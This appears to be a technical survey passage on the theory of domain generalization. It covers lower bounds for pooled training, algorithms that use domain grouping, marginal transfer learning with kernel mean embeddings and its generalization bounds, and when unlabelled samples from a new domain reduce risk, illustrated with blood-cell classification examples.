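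Their experiment is more persuasive. They generated ColoredMNIST domains with random colour rates and tested on a domain where colour carries no information, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Pooled ERM reached 67.0% with 4 training domains, 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192. The gap to 75% shrank by a factor of about three between 20 and 192 domains, consistent with a 1/√N rate, and shrank faster than that rate between 4 and 20. Each domain added its own images, so the number of examples grew with the number of domains.

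### The worst μ depends on N

A minimax bound uses the worst μ for each N. In the two-predictor example, the worst margin is 0.75/√N, so the worst μ changes as N grows. A real learner faces one fixed μ. If the margin is 0.1, the excess risk is 0.016 with 100 domains and less than 0.0001 with 1,000, whereas a 1/√N rate would reduce it only by a factor of about three.

Gouk and colleagues concede that the worst-case μ may be of no practical interest, so they also study more restricted families. But each of these families has its own worst case. The bounds can't show that pooled ERM is the best method for a particular hospital's patients, or that a hundred domains are too few there. They do rule out any method that needs fewer domains than the bounds require on every μ.

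These lower bounds also concern average domain risk. For a guarantee on most new domains, Dwork and colleagues prove a separate lower bound in terms of what they call the domain shattering dimension. Some researchers drop μ altogether. *Rural Readiness* (2026) gives lower bounds for domains that an adversary chooses. These bounds hold even when the learner is compared with classifiers that make no errors on the target domain, so the difficulty there doesn't come from noisy labels.

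### Knowing which examples belong together

The lower bounds limit the number of domains and don't account for computing time. A learner that knows which examples came from the same domain can sometimes quickly solve a problem for which no fast method on pooled data is known. Garg and colleagues show this in a model with the same two stages as before. The data arrive as N separate sets. The learner isn't told which domain produced each set, and two sets may come from the same domain.

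Decision trees are Garg and colleagues' clearest case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the label at the leaf the input reaches. For trees with s leaves over q yes-or-no attributes, the fastest known method for ordinary learning takes time q^{O(log s)}, which grows faster than any polynomial. Garg and colleagues assume that each domain is one leaf, so all examples in a data set have the same results on the tests along the path to that leaf.

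In a made-up decision tree for a disease, patients with a fever have it if they also have a rash, and patients without a fever have it if they have recently travelled. One clinic sends in three patients, all positive.

| Patient | Fever | Rash | Cough | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |

The algorithm keeps every condition that all three satisfy: fever, rash and no cough. It does the same for each data set with positive labels and ignores the negative ones. It then labels a new patient positive if the patient satisfies all the conditions kept from at least one data set. It doesn't need to search over trees.

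The rule from this clinic is too strict, because it includes "no cough" only by accident. It would mislabel a coughing patient with a fever and a rash, but a fourth patient with a cough would have removed that requirement. The rule can't make the opposite mistake, because every patient in the clinic has a fever and a rash. Those two requirements always stay in the rule, so any patient who meets it has the disease.

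The method fails without the grouping. Some positive patients have a fever and others don't, some have a rash and others don't, and the pooled positives may have no condition in common. The learner would first have to work out which patients belong to the same group.

The remaining errors have two sources. The training data may include no clinic for a certain leaf. A leaf with probability r is missing with probability (1 − r)^N, and r(1 − r)^N is at most 1/N, so all the leaves together contribute at most s/N. Accidental conditions are the other source. There are 2q possible conditions, since each attribute can be required to be yes or no. Imagine drawing n + 1 patients from a leaf and holding one back at random as the test. An accidental condition causes an error only if the test patient is the one patient of the n + 1 who violates it, and the chance of that is at most 1/(n + 1). Adding these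 up, the expected error is less than

$$\frac sN+\frac{2q}n.$$

With 8 leaves and 20 attributes, 160 domains of 800 examples each bring it to 0.10. More examples per domain reduce only the second term, so the grouping saves computing time but the learner still needs many domains. The assumption is also severe, since it means that every example in a domain has the same label, which isn't true of any hospital's blood cells.

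Their second result has a more natural setting, in which all domains share one true rule but the labels are noisy, with a different error rate in each domain. For example, one expert might mislabel 5% of cells and another 30%. Garg and colleagues train a classifier within each domain, using a method that tolerates a constant error rate, and use it to relabel one held-out example from that domain. The N relabelled examples are almost certainly correct, so an ordinary learner can then train on them. They note that no efficient algorithm was known, even for simple classes of rules, when the error rate can vary from one example to the next.

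In their third result, the grouping also reduces the number of training domains needed. Some features predict the label in every domain, and others do so only in some. Garg and colleagues assume that the reliable features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every domain. They also assume that each unreliable feature has at least a 10% chance of correlating only weakly with the label in a random domain. The algorithm discards any feature whose correlation with the label is weak in even one training domain, then fits a predictor to the remaining features.

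An unreliable feature survives N domains with probability at most 0.9^N, so the number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This number doesn't depend on the target error, because more examples per domain are enough to reduce the error. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which use single-point domains that violate the assumption that the reliable features have the same distribution in every domain.

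The logarithmic bound still has a sizeable constant. For 547 features and 95% confidence, the argument requires about 110 domains. Garg and colleagues tried a variant of the method that used 547 words to tell faculty web pages from student pages. They trained on only four universities and tested on 100 others. The variant generally made fewer errors than choosing the words with the highest overall correlation. One of the words most strongly correlated with student pages was "19", because some universities' student pages had been downloaded at 7 p.m. and the files included the time.

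## How does marginal transfer learning adapt to a new domain without labels, and what is proved about it?

Pooled ERM applies one rule to every patient. A pathologist instead looks at where a new patient's unlabeled cells cluster on the scatter plots and draws the boundary to suit them. Marginal transfer learning, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed in 2011, uses the records of past patients to learn how the boundary should depend on where the cells cluster.

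In a made-up example, calibration shifts all of a patient's CD45 readings up or down by the same amount, and lymphocytes are the cells at least 10 units above the patient's average. Patient A has an average of 40 and patient B an average of 60. A cell with a reading of 55 is a lymphocyte in A, where the cut-off is 50, but not in B, where it is 70. No fixed cut-off works for both patients, but the rule "at least 10 units above the patient's average" does, and the average can be computed from unlabelled readings.

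The predictor has two inputs, the marginal P_X of the domain and the individual input x, so Blanchard and colleagues write it as f(P_X, x). Once P_X is fixed, f(P_X, ·) is an ordinary classifier for that domain. The learner doesn't observe P_X, so it uses the empirical marginal P̂_X, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n observed inputs. Example j from training domain i has the extended input (P̂ᵢ, x_ij) and the label y_ij.

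For a new domain, the user supplies the empirical marginal of the n_T unlabelled inputs, which selects the classifier. This classifier can also label inputs outside that sample. Marginal transfer learning trains only once for all future domains, whereas most unsupervised domain adaptation methods must retrain for each new target.

### An ordinary risk on a larger input

The natural goal is a low average domain risk when the predictor knows the marginal exactly, as it would with an infinite test sample:

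$$R^{\infty}_\mu(f)=\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(P_X,x),y)\big].$$

This looks like a risk over two levels of sampling, but it is equal to an ordinary risk with one distribution. A draw from μ amounts to drawing a marginal and then drawing a posterior from those that μ pairs with that marginal. The input x depends only on the marginal, so changing the order of the draws leaves all the probabilities the same:

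1. Draw a marginal P_X.
2. Draw an input x from P_X.
3. Draw a posterior from those that go with P_X.
4. Draw the label y for x from that posterior.

Steps 1 and 2 produce the extended input x̃ = (P_X, x), and steps 3 and 4 produce its label. If Q is the resulting distribution of (x̃, y), then

$$R^{\infty}_\mu(f)=\mathbb E_{(\tilde x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x),y)\big].$$

Facts about ordinary learning now carry over. The best classifier, for example, predicts the more probable label for each pair (P_X, x). If domains with a certain marginal label a certain cell "lymphocyte" 70% of the time, the best prediction is "lymphocyte", and it is wrong 30% of the time however much data the learner has. (The average risk can match the best achievable in each domain separately if the marginal determines the posterior.)

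The extended examples are still not independent draws from Q, because training examples from one patient share a marginal. The learner also has only an estimate of each marginal.

### Kernels for points and for distributions

Blanchard and colleagues build f with kernels. A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a symmetric function that scores how similar two objects are. For any objects xᵢ and weights aᵢ, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must be non-negative. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2s²), which equals 1 for identical points, 0.61 for points a distance s apart and 0.01 at distance 3s.

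A weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs gives a predictor, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x). Its squared norm is ‖f‖² = Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the norm is large when f changes sharply between similar points. All such functions and their limits form the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* of k. Each kernel also has a map Φ that turns an object into a vector, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). In terms of these vectors, every f in the space is linear, which gives

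$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|.$$

A predictor f with a small norm gives similar outputs for similar objects. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, minimize the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where a larger λ penalizes large norms more heavily.

Marginal transfer learning also needs a kernel that compares whole distributions. The first step is the *kernel mean embedding*. Take a kernel k′ on single inputs, with map Φ′, and represent a distribution by the average of its vectors, Ψ(P) = E[Φ′(x)] for x drawn from P. With a Gaussian k′, the embedding of a sample is a smoothed histogram. The inner product of two samples' embeddings is the average similarity between their members:

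$$\langle\Psi(\hat P),\Psi(\hat P')\rangle=\frac1{nn'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n'}k'(x_i,x'_j).$$

If k′ is the inner product of two inputs, the embedding is the sample mean, so distributions with equal means get the same embedding. A *universal* kernel, whose space contains a close approximation to every continuous function on a compact set of inputs, gives different distributions different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is universal.

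The inner product of embeddings is already a kernel on distributions, but it can't produce a classifier that responds to the spread of the new sample. It produces only functions of the form E[w(x)], for some fixed w, and these are linear in P. The value of such a function on an even mixture of two distributions is always halfway between its values on the two. Variance is not linear in this way. A group of cells whose readings are all 0 has zero variance, and so does a group whose readings are all 1, but an even mixture of the two has variance ¼.

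Blanchard and colleagues therefore apply a second, nonlinear kernel K to the embeddings. A Gaussian version is

$$k_P(P,P')=K\big(\Psi(P),\Psi(P')\big)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Psi(P)-\Psi(P')\|^2}{2s_P^2}\right).$$

The kernel on extended inputs is the product

$$k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=k_P(P,P')\,k_X(x,x'),$$

where k_X is another kernel on single inputs. Two extended inputs count as similar only if the cells are similar and the patients are similar. If the inputs lie in a compact set and k′, K and k_X are all universal, the product is universal too, so the predictors can approximate any continuous function of the marginal and the input. Simpler choices are possible. In the blood-cell experiments of 2017, k_P was Gaussian and the other two kernels were linear, so a patient entered only through the average value of each attribute.

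### The algorithm and its predictor

The learner solves

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell\big(f(\hat P_i,x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big)+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

With labels +1 and −1 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f), this is a support vector machine on the extended inputs, and existing software can solve it. For a new domain with empirical marginal P̂_T, the solution has the form

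$$\hat f(\hat P_T,x)=\sum_{i=1}^N k_P(\hat P_i,\hat P_T)\sum_{j=1}^n\alpha_{ij}\,y_{ij}\,k_X(x_{ij},x),$$

with weights α_ij ≥ 0, many of them usually zero. Each training cell votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more if the cell resembles x. The factor k_P then scales all the votes of a training patient by that patient's similarity to the new one.

Suppose patient A's cells give x a total score of +1.0 and patient B's cells give it −1.5. With equal weights the total is −0.5, so the classifier labels x as not a lymphocyte. If the scores are instead weighted by the new patient's similarity to each patient, 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the total becomes 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, and the classifier labels x as a lymphocyte.

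Standard solvers for this method take time between (Nn)² and (Nn)³, and ten patients with a thousand cells each give a kernel matrix with 100 million entries. Blanchard and colleagues avoid the matrix by approximating Gaussian kernels with random features. They draw L random frequencies and summarize each sample by its average cosine and sine at each frequency, which gives 2L numbers. A product of two Gaussian kernels is, after rescaling, a Gaussian kernel on the two vectors joined together, so they append the cell's attributes to the summary and apply random frequencies again. Training a linear classifier on the result takes time proportional to Nn.

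In their 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues also suggest how to use a few labels from the new domain if they become available. The learner fits an ordinary kernel classifier to those labels, but replaces the penalty ‖f‖² with ‖f − f̂(P̂_T, ·)‖². This keeps the classifier close to the one chosen from the unlabelled sample unless moving away fits the labels well enough to outweigh the penalty.

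### Pooled training as a constant kernel

A simple family of kernels on marginals shows how the method relates to pooled ERM. Let k_P be 1 when two marginals are equal and τ when they differ.

With τ = 1, k_P is constant, so every training patient gets the same weight whoever the new patient is. The algorithm becomes pooled training with kernel k_X, provided all domains have the same number of examples. With τ = 0, the algorithm trains N separate classifiers. A new patient has zero similarity to every training patient, so the score is always zero. Values in between let the training domains share information, as in multi-task learning, but this doesn't help with a new domain because all the training domains get the same weight τ. Blanchard and colleagues found that pooling always did better on new domains.

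The Gaussian k_P can distinguish among training domains, and its width s_P controls how sharply. A very large width makes all patients equally similar, which reduces the method to pooling, while a very small width makes every patient unlike every other.

### A uniform bound with two rates

The 2017 preprint gives a bound on the gap between training error and R^∞_μ. It needs three conditions:

- The loss is at most B_ℓ, and it changes by at most L_ℓ times the change in the score.
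- The kernels are bounded, with k_X(x, x) ≤ B², k′(x, x) ≤ B′² and K(v, v) ≤ B_K², where B and B′ are at least 1.
- The map Φ_K of the second kernel satisfies ‖Φ_K(v) − Φ_K(w)‖ ≤ L_K‖v − w‖^α for some α between 0 and 1.

The exponent α measures how smoothly K responds to a small change in an embedding. It is 1 for the Gaussian K. Let R̂(f) be the training error computed with the estimated marginals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ r satisfies

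$$\big|\hat R(f)-R^\infty_\mu(f)\big|\le c\left[rBL_\ell\left(B'L_K\Big(\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{\alpha/2}+\frac{B_K}{\sqrt N}\right)+B_\ell\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right],$$

where c is a numerical constant.

The 1/√N terms have the same rate as in the pooled bound. The term with n is new and comes from the error in estimating the marginals. For a less smooth kernel such as exp(−‖v − w‖), α is ½ and this term falls only as n^(−1/4). At 10,000 cells, that factor is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a Gaussian K.

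### The error from estimating each marginal

The proof first replaces every estimated marginal P̂ᵢ in the training error with the true marginal Pᵢ and bounds the change.

1. The embedding of a sample is an average of n independent vectors, each of length at most B′, whose mean is the embedding of the true marginal. By Hoeffding's inequality for vectors, the two embeddings are at most 3B′√(ln(2/δ)/n) apart with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of attributes per cell doesn't appear.
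2. The inequality for |f(x) − f(x′)| applies to extended inputs as well. Because the kernel is a product, it gives |f(P̂, x) − f(P, x)| ≤ rBL_K‖Ψ(P̂) − Ψ(P)‖^α for every x.
3. Combining the two gives the preprint's lemma on estimated marginals. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ r and every x,

$$\big|f(\hat P,x)-f(P,x)\big|\le3rBB'L_K\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2}.$$

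4. The lemma has to hold for all N training domains at once. Allowing each a failure probability of δ/N turns ln(2/δ) into ln(2N/δ), which is where ln N comes from.
5. Multiplying by L_ℓ converts a change in score into a change in loss.

### The error from sampling examples and domains

The rest of the proof uses the true marginals and follows the two-part argument for pooled ERM, which generalizes first from the examples to the training domains and then from those domains to a new one.

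The only new ingredient is the complexity of the class. For predictors with norm at most r, the best fit to random signs on k extended inputs is

$$\sup_{\|f\|\le r}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\sigma_if(\tilde x_i)=\frac rk\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^k\sigma_i\Phi(\tilde x_i)\Big\|.$$

Vectors with random signs largely cancel when added, so the expected squared length of their sum is only the sum of their squared lengths, which is at most kB²B_K². The complexity is therefore at most rBB_K/√k. This bound holds even in a space with infinitely many dimensions, because it depends on the limit on the norm rather than on the number of parameters.

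Setting k = Nn gives the example term, and setting k = N gives the domain term. The example term is smaller, so the constant c in the theorem absorbs it.

### Why more domains are not enough

The pooled bound shrinks to zero as N grows, even if each domain has a single example. Here the first term does not shrink unless n grows as well, and it rises slightly with the number of domains because of ln N.

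The following table compares different ways to divide 20,000 labels. Every constant is one, α = 1, δ = 0.05, and the sampling term B_ℓ√(ln(1/δ)/N) is left out. The values are for comparing the rows and don't predict actual error.

| Domains N | Examples per domain n | Marginal term | Domain term | Sum | Pooled rate, 1/√(Nn) + 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
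| 50 | 400 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.03 |

The pooled rate keeps improving as the labels spread over more domains, but the sum for marginal transfer learning is lowest at around 50.

A larger n is needed because estimated marginals can produce an error that averaging over domains doesn't remove. Suppose a predictor uses the square of the domain's mean reading. In every domain, the square of the sample mean is too high on average by the variance of the readings divided by n. With ten readings of variance 1, the excess is 0.1 on average, however many domains there are. For a smooth function like this one, though, the excess falls as 1/n, so the 1/√n in the bound is probably pessimistic.

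### A finite sample from the new domain

The risk R^∞_μ assumes an infinite test sample, but a real user has n_T inputs. The lemma on estimated marginals applies to the new domain just as it does to a training domain. With probability at least 1 − δ over the test sample, using it in place of the true marginal changes the loss on any input by at most

$$3\,rBB'L_\ell L_K\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n_T}\right)^{\alpha/2}.$$

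Here ln N does not appear because only one new domain is involved. The lemma also holds for all x simultaneously, so the user may classify the same cells used to estimate the marginal.

With α = 1, δ = 0.05 and all other constants equal to one, this extra error is 0.18 for 1,000 cells, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.02 for 100,000. It is small for a full blood sample, but not for a patient with only a handful of readings.

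### Training and test samples of the same size

The journal version of 2021 replaces the bound. Blanchard and colleagues start from a different target, the risk when the new domain supplies a sample of the same kind as the training domains did. If every training domain has n examples, the predictor gets n unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Write R^n_μ for this risk, and B₀ for the largest loss that a score of zero can incur. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ r satisfies

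$$\big|\hat R(f)-R^{n}_\mu(f)\big|\le(B_0+L_\ell rBB_K)\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}+2}{\sqrt N}.$$

This bound has no term in n. The estimated marginals are as noisy in training as they will be in use, so the training error already includes the effect of the noise. Examples within a data set need not be independent, so the theorem also covers the looser sampling model from the first section. The loss no longer needs an upper bound, because a predictor with a bounded norm has bounded scores. The theorem therefore covers the hinge and logistic losses.

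A second theorem relates this risk to R^∞_μ. It requires independent examples within each domain and gives

$$\big|R^{n}_\mu(f)-R^\infty_\mu(f)\big|\le2rBL_\ell L_KB'^{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha/2}.$$

The argument is the same as in the lemma, but it bounds the error in expectation instead of with high probability. The expected squared distance between the embeddings of a sample and its true marginal is at most B′²/n. The theorem requires only a bound on the error averaged over domains, not one that holds in all N domains at once, so ln N disappears.

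Adding the two bounds gives a gap of order 1/√N + n^(−α/2) for the risk with a known marginal. The number of examples n still has to grow for this gap to vanish, but N and n can now grow at any rates relative to each other. The second theorem, with n_T in place of n, gives the average effect on risk of having only a finite test sample.

For the hinge loss, with kernels bounded by 1 and r = 1, the 1/√N bound equals 1.67 for 20 domains at 95% confidence. The loss can't exceed 2 here, so the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 5,600 domains.

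A laboratory can also use the two rates to decide how far to subsample its data to save computing time. With α = 1, the error from n examples per domain matches the error from N domains when n is about N, so, judging by the rates alone, a laboratory with a few dozen patients loses little by keeping a thousand cells from each. For α below 1, the paper gives the requirement as N^α examples, but it should be N^(1/α). With α = ½ and N = 100, the paper's formula gives 10 examples, for which n^(−α/2) is 0.56 and 1/√N is 0.1. The two are equal at 10,000 examples.

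### Universal consistency

A learner is *universally consistent* if its risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the amount of data grows, whatever distribution produced the data. For marginal transfer learning, this lowest risk is the infimum over all functions of a marginal and an input, and the convergence must hold for every meta-distribution μ.

All versions of the result require a loss that is Lipschitz in the score and bounded at a score of zero, a compact set of inputs, and bounded universal kernels. They differ in their conditions on the sample sizes and the penalty λ.

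| Version | Target | Conditions as the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | R^∞_μ | N and n → ∞, N at most a power of n, N/ln n → ∞; λ → 0 and λ·min(N/ln n, (n/ln n)^α) → ∞ |
| 2021, fixed sampling of data sets | R^n_μ | N → ∞; λ → 0 and λN/ln N → ∞ |
| 2021, growing data sets | R^∞_μ | N and n → ∞ at any rates; λ → 0 and λ·min(N, n^α) → ∞ |

The results for R^∞_μ also need the smoothness condition on K.

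The proof combines the uniform bound with universality. Because the kernel is universal, some f₀ in its space has a risk within ε/2 of the lowest possible. Because the learner could have chosen the zero function, its solution f̂ has a norm of at most √(B₀/λ). This norm can serve as r in the uniform bound, and the conditions on λ make the resulting gap, call it g, go to zero. Then

$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\lambda\|\hat f\|^2+g\le\hat R(f_0)+\lambda\|f_0\|^2+g\le R(f_0)+\lambda\|f_0\|^2+2g.$$

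The middle inequality holds because f̂ minimizes the penalized training error. As λ and g go to zero, the right-hand side drops below the lowest possible risk plus ε.

In the second row of the table, n can stay fixed, but the target is then weaker. At n = 1, the sample from the new domain is x itself, so f(P̂_X, x) depends only on x, and the method converges to the best risk a pooled rule can achieve. A larger sample gives more information about the marginal, so the best achievable risk can be lower.

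Consistency does not imply a rate of convergence. For some μ, the norm of f₀ can be very large, and then λ‖f₀‖² becomes small only after training on very many domains. Consistency is therefore compatible with the lower bounds in the previous section, where the worst μ changes with N. A rate follows if some predictor f* with norm at most r achieves the lowest possible risk. Minimizing the training error over predictors with norm at most r then gives an excess risk of at most twice the uniform bound, which is of order 1/√N + n^(−α/2).

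### More than two classes

These theorems cover two classes or a numerical label, and the 2017 preprint lists more than two classes as future work. The proof extends to M classes without much trouble, though with a drawback. The predictor then gives M scores for each extended input, and the penalty applies to the sum of the M squared norms.

The step that estimates marginals needs no change if the loss is Lipschitz in the vector of scores, because the joint norm limits how far all M scores can move together. The complexity term grows by a factor of at most √(2M) when a standard inequality for vector-valued predictors replaces each random sign with M separate signs, one for each class. For eight types of blood cell, this factor is 4, so the same guarantee needs sixteen times as many domains. The factor comes from the simplest argument, and a more careful one could reduce it.

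### Learning an operator from marginals to predictors

*Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger, 2023) raises two objections to marginal transfer learning. First, no one had given the rate at which its excess risk goes to zero. Second, it uses one kernel k_X for all domains. The classifier for any new domain is a weighted sum of k_X-similarities, so it always has the smoothness of k_X, although the right predictor may be smooth in one domain and periodic in another.

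Their alternative applies to numerical labels and the squared loss. Let m_P be the kernel mean embedding of a domain's marginal, and let f_P(x) be the average label at x in that domain. They assume that a single linear operator G connects the two:

$$f_P=G\,m_P+\varepsilon,\qquad (G\,m)(x)=\int m(x')\,\beta(x,x')\,dx'.$$

Here ε is a random function with mean zero that doesn't depend on the marginal. The learner finds the function β in two steps.

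1. In each training domain, fit a predictor to the labelled examples by ridge regression, with a kernel chosen for that domain.
2. Fit β so that G maps the embedding of each training sample to the predictor from step 1, with a penalty on the size of β.

For a new domain, the user computes the embedding of the unlabelled sample and applies G.

Holzleitner and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk for a known marginal is at most

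$$C(n)\,\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{\delta^2}\,N^{-1/(1+q)},$$

where C(n) decreases with n but does not go to zero. The exponent q, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions in the space of embeddings matter. The rate is 1/√N at q = 1 and approaches 1/N as q approaches 0, so it can be faster than the one for marginal transfer learning. The dependence on δ is much worse. At 95% confidence, the factor in δ is about 1,750, and if q = 1 it takes three million domains to cancel it.

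The theorem also needs much stronger assumptions, one of which is linearity. If a new marginal is an even mixture of two others, its predictor must be the average of theirs, apart from the noise ε. A cut-off that moves with the patient's average reading violates this, because averaging two cut-off rules gives a rule with two steps instead of a single cut-off in the middle.

Another assumption requires every domain to give probability to the whole input space, with no region that is rare in one domain and common in another. The paper's own numerical example violates this assumption because its inputs fall only within an interval that differs between domains.

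A third assumption puts a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of an operator that describes how the embeddings vary. This can't hold for inputs that range over an interval, because the eigenvalues have a finite sum and so infinitely many of them must be close to zero. The theorem probably holds without this assumption. The main step of the proof bounds the learned operator's average error on embeddings of finite samples. Each of these embeddings equals the exact one plus noise with mean zero, so the average squared error on exact embeddings can't be larger.

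The assumptions about estimation errors are harder to repair, and they are why the bound goes to zero with n fixed. Holzleitner and colleagues assume that the errors from step 1 average to zero. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions towards zero, so this is only approximately true, and only when the penalty is small. They also assume that the error in a sample's embedding, after G has acted on it, is independent of the embedding, even though the embedding contains that error.

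Suppose each domain is described by one number, its mean. The true means have variance 1, and each sample has ten inputs with variance 10, so the sample mean adds noise with variance 1. Regressing the domains' predictors on the noisy means gives half the true slope, however many domains there are. Half the slope is right if the new domain also supplies ten inputs, but wrong if its marginal is known, which is the case the theorem covers, so n has to grow here too. Holzleitner and colleagues describe their assumptions as groundwork and leave a complete statistical analysis to later research.

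## When does an unlabelled sample from the new domain help?

With enough domains and examples, marginal transfer learning approaches the lowest risk of any predictor that knows the marginal as well as the input. To judge how much that is worth, Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest average risk that three kinds of predictor can reach:

- R\*_pool, for a predictor that sees only the input x;
- R\*_marg, for a predictor that sees x and the marginal of its domain;
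- R\*_full, for a predictor that sees x and knows the whole domain, including its posterior.

Their framework allows any side information about the domain, such as the marginal. Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable risk, so R\*_pool ≥ R\*_marg ≥ R\*_full. An unlabelled sample can reduce this risk by at most R\*_pool − R\*_marg. Closing the remaining gap, R\*_marg − R\*_full, requires labels from the new domain.

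### When the marginal determines the posterior

Blanchard and colleagues give a condition under which nothing is out of reach. Suppose some fixed function F satisfies P(Y|X) = F(P_X) for almost every domain, meaning all domains except a set that μ produces with probability zero. The learner doesn't have to know F. Let R\*_P be the lowest risk of any classifier on domain P, and let f\* be the predictor f(P_X, x) with the lowest average domain risk. Then, for almost every P,

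$$R_P\big(f^*(P_X,\cdot)\big)=R^*_P.$$

The proof compares f\* with a predictor built from F.

1. On any domain P, f\*(P_X, ·) is one particular classifier, so its risk is at least R\*_P.
2. Define h as follows. Given a marginal, apply F to get the posterior, and let h(P_X, ·) be the best classifier for that marginal and posterior. On almost every domain the risk of h is exactly R\*_P.
3. Since f\* has the lowest average risk, its average risk is at most that of h, which is the average of R\*_P.
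4. The difference R_P(f\*(P_X, ·)) − R\*_P is therefore never negative, and its average is not positive. It must be zero for almost every domain.

The CD45 example in the previous section meets the condition because the cut-off is always 10 units above the patient's average. Blanchard and colleagues point out that gating meets it too, at least implicitly, since the expert labels the cells by looking only at plots of unlabelled data. This holds for one expert, but two experts with different habits could gate the same plot differently.

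The condition is stronger than classification requires, because the marginal only has to determine the best classifier, not the full posterior. For example, if two experts mislabel cells at random, at different rates below one half, their posteriors differ, but the more probable label for each cell is the same.

In another respect, the condition is weak because F can be any function, however abrupt. Suppose two instruments produce average readings 0.01 units apart and need cut-offs 10 units apart. The marginals differ, so the condition holds. But if readings have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 1,000 cells is typically off by about 0.3, and a laboratory would need millions of cells to tell the instruments apart.

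### Domains that share a marginal

If two domains have the same marginal but different posteriors, f(P_X, x) gives both the same classifier, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. Suppose a certain cell has the label "lymphocyte" with probability 0.9 in 60% of the domains with a given marginal, and with probability 0.2 in the other 40%. The average probability is 0.62, so the best prediction is "lymphocyte", which is wrong 38% of the time. Someone who knew the domain would be wrong only 14% of the time.

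The loss of 0.24 is the share of domains that get the wrong prediction, 0.4, times the *margin* in those domains, 0.6. The margin is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. Zhu and colleagues prove in general that the gap R\*_marg − R\*_full is at most the probability that the best classifier for the marginal and the best classifier for the domain disagree, and at least that probability times the average margin where they disagree. With two labels, as here, the gap equals the lower bound. With more labels it can be larger, because the predicted label may not be the second most likely in that domain. Blanchard and colleagues had already shown in 2021 when the gap is zero, but not how large it can be otherwise.

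### The gain over pooled training

With two labels, the same formula gives the gain, R\*_pool − R\*_marg, as the expected margin over the inputs where knowing the marginal changes the best label. A sample that only moves a label's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the prediction, so it gives no gain.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guaranteed gain under *posterior drift*, where the best label for an input varies between domains. Suppose every margin is at least γ. Suppose also that, for a random input, two independent draws of the side information that could accompany it lead to different best labels with probability at least ε. Whenever the two labels differ, at least one differs from the pooled prediction, so the pooled prediction disagrees with the informed one with probability at least ε/2. Each disagreement costs at least γ, and hence

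$$R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{marg}}\ge\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If 10% of annotators always call a sentence offensive, the others never do, and the side information identifies which kind each annotator is, the bound is 0.09 and the true gain is 0.10. If all annotators read the same sentences, though, the marginal is useless as side information, which has to come from something else, such as a profile of the annotator.

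*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) gives a similar lower bound for pooled predictors that sum separate contributions from two parts of an input's representation. The extra loss is at least proportional to the variance between domains times the squared effect of a domain change on the class scores. More training data can't remove it, because no predictor of this form can represent the best rule.

At the other extreme, one classifier is best for every domain, as in most image collections, and the unlabelled sample gives no gain. A limited class of predictors may still improve with the sample as an extra input, because that input makes the class richer. Zhu and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears as the class grows.

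### Rotated ellipses

Blanchard and colleagues (all their figures below come from the 2017 preprint) built a synthetic problem that meets their condition exactly. Each domain is an ellipse with its long axis tilted at a random angle between 45° and 135° from the horizontal. Points lie evenly over the ellipse and are labelled by whether they fall left or right of the long axis. The marginal determines the tilt, which determines how points are labelled, so the lowest possible error is zero. All the ellipses have the same centre, so the average input doesn't help identify the tilt and the learner has to use the spread of the inputs.

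They trained on 16, 64 or 256 domains and tested on ten new domains of a million points each. The error rates of marginal transfer learning were:

| Examples per domain n | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.01% | 33.08% | 31.69% |
| 16 | 31.55% | 31.03% | 30.96% |
| 32 | 30.44% | 29.31% | 23.87% |
| 256 | 23.78% | 7.22% | 1.27% |

With 256 examples per domain, adding domains helps a great deal, because each one gives another example of how the tilt relates to the boundary. With 8 examples per domain, sixteen times as many domains lower the error by only about four percentage points, because eight examples give a poor estimate of the tilt. More examples per domain are not enough on their own either, since 16 domains of 256 examples still leave an error of 23.78%. The total number of labels matters less than how they are divided. Splitting the same 4,096 labels into 256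 domains of 16 raises the error to 30.96%. These results fit the bound, in which N and n both have to grow.

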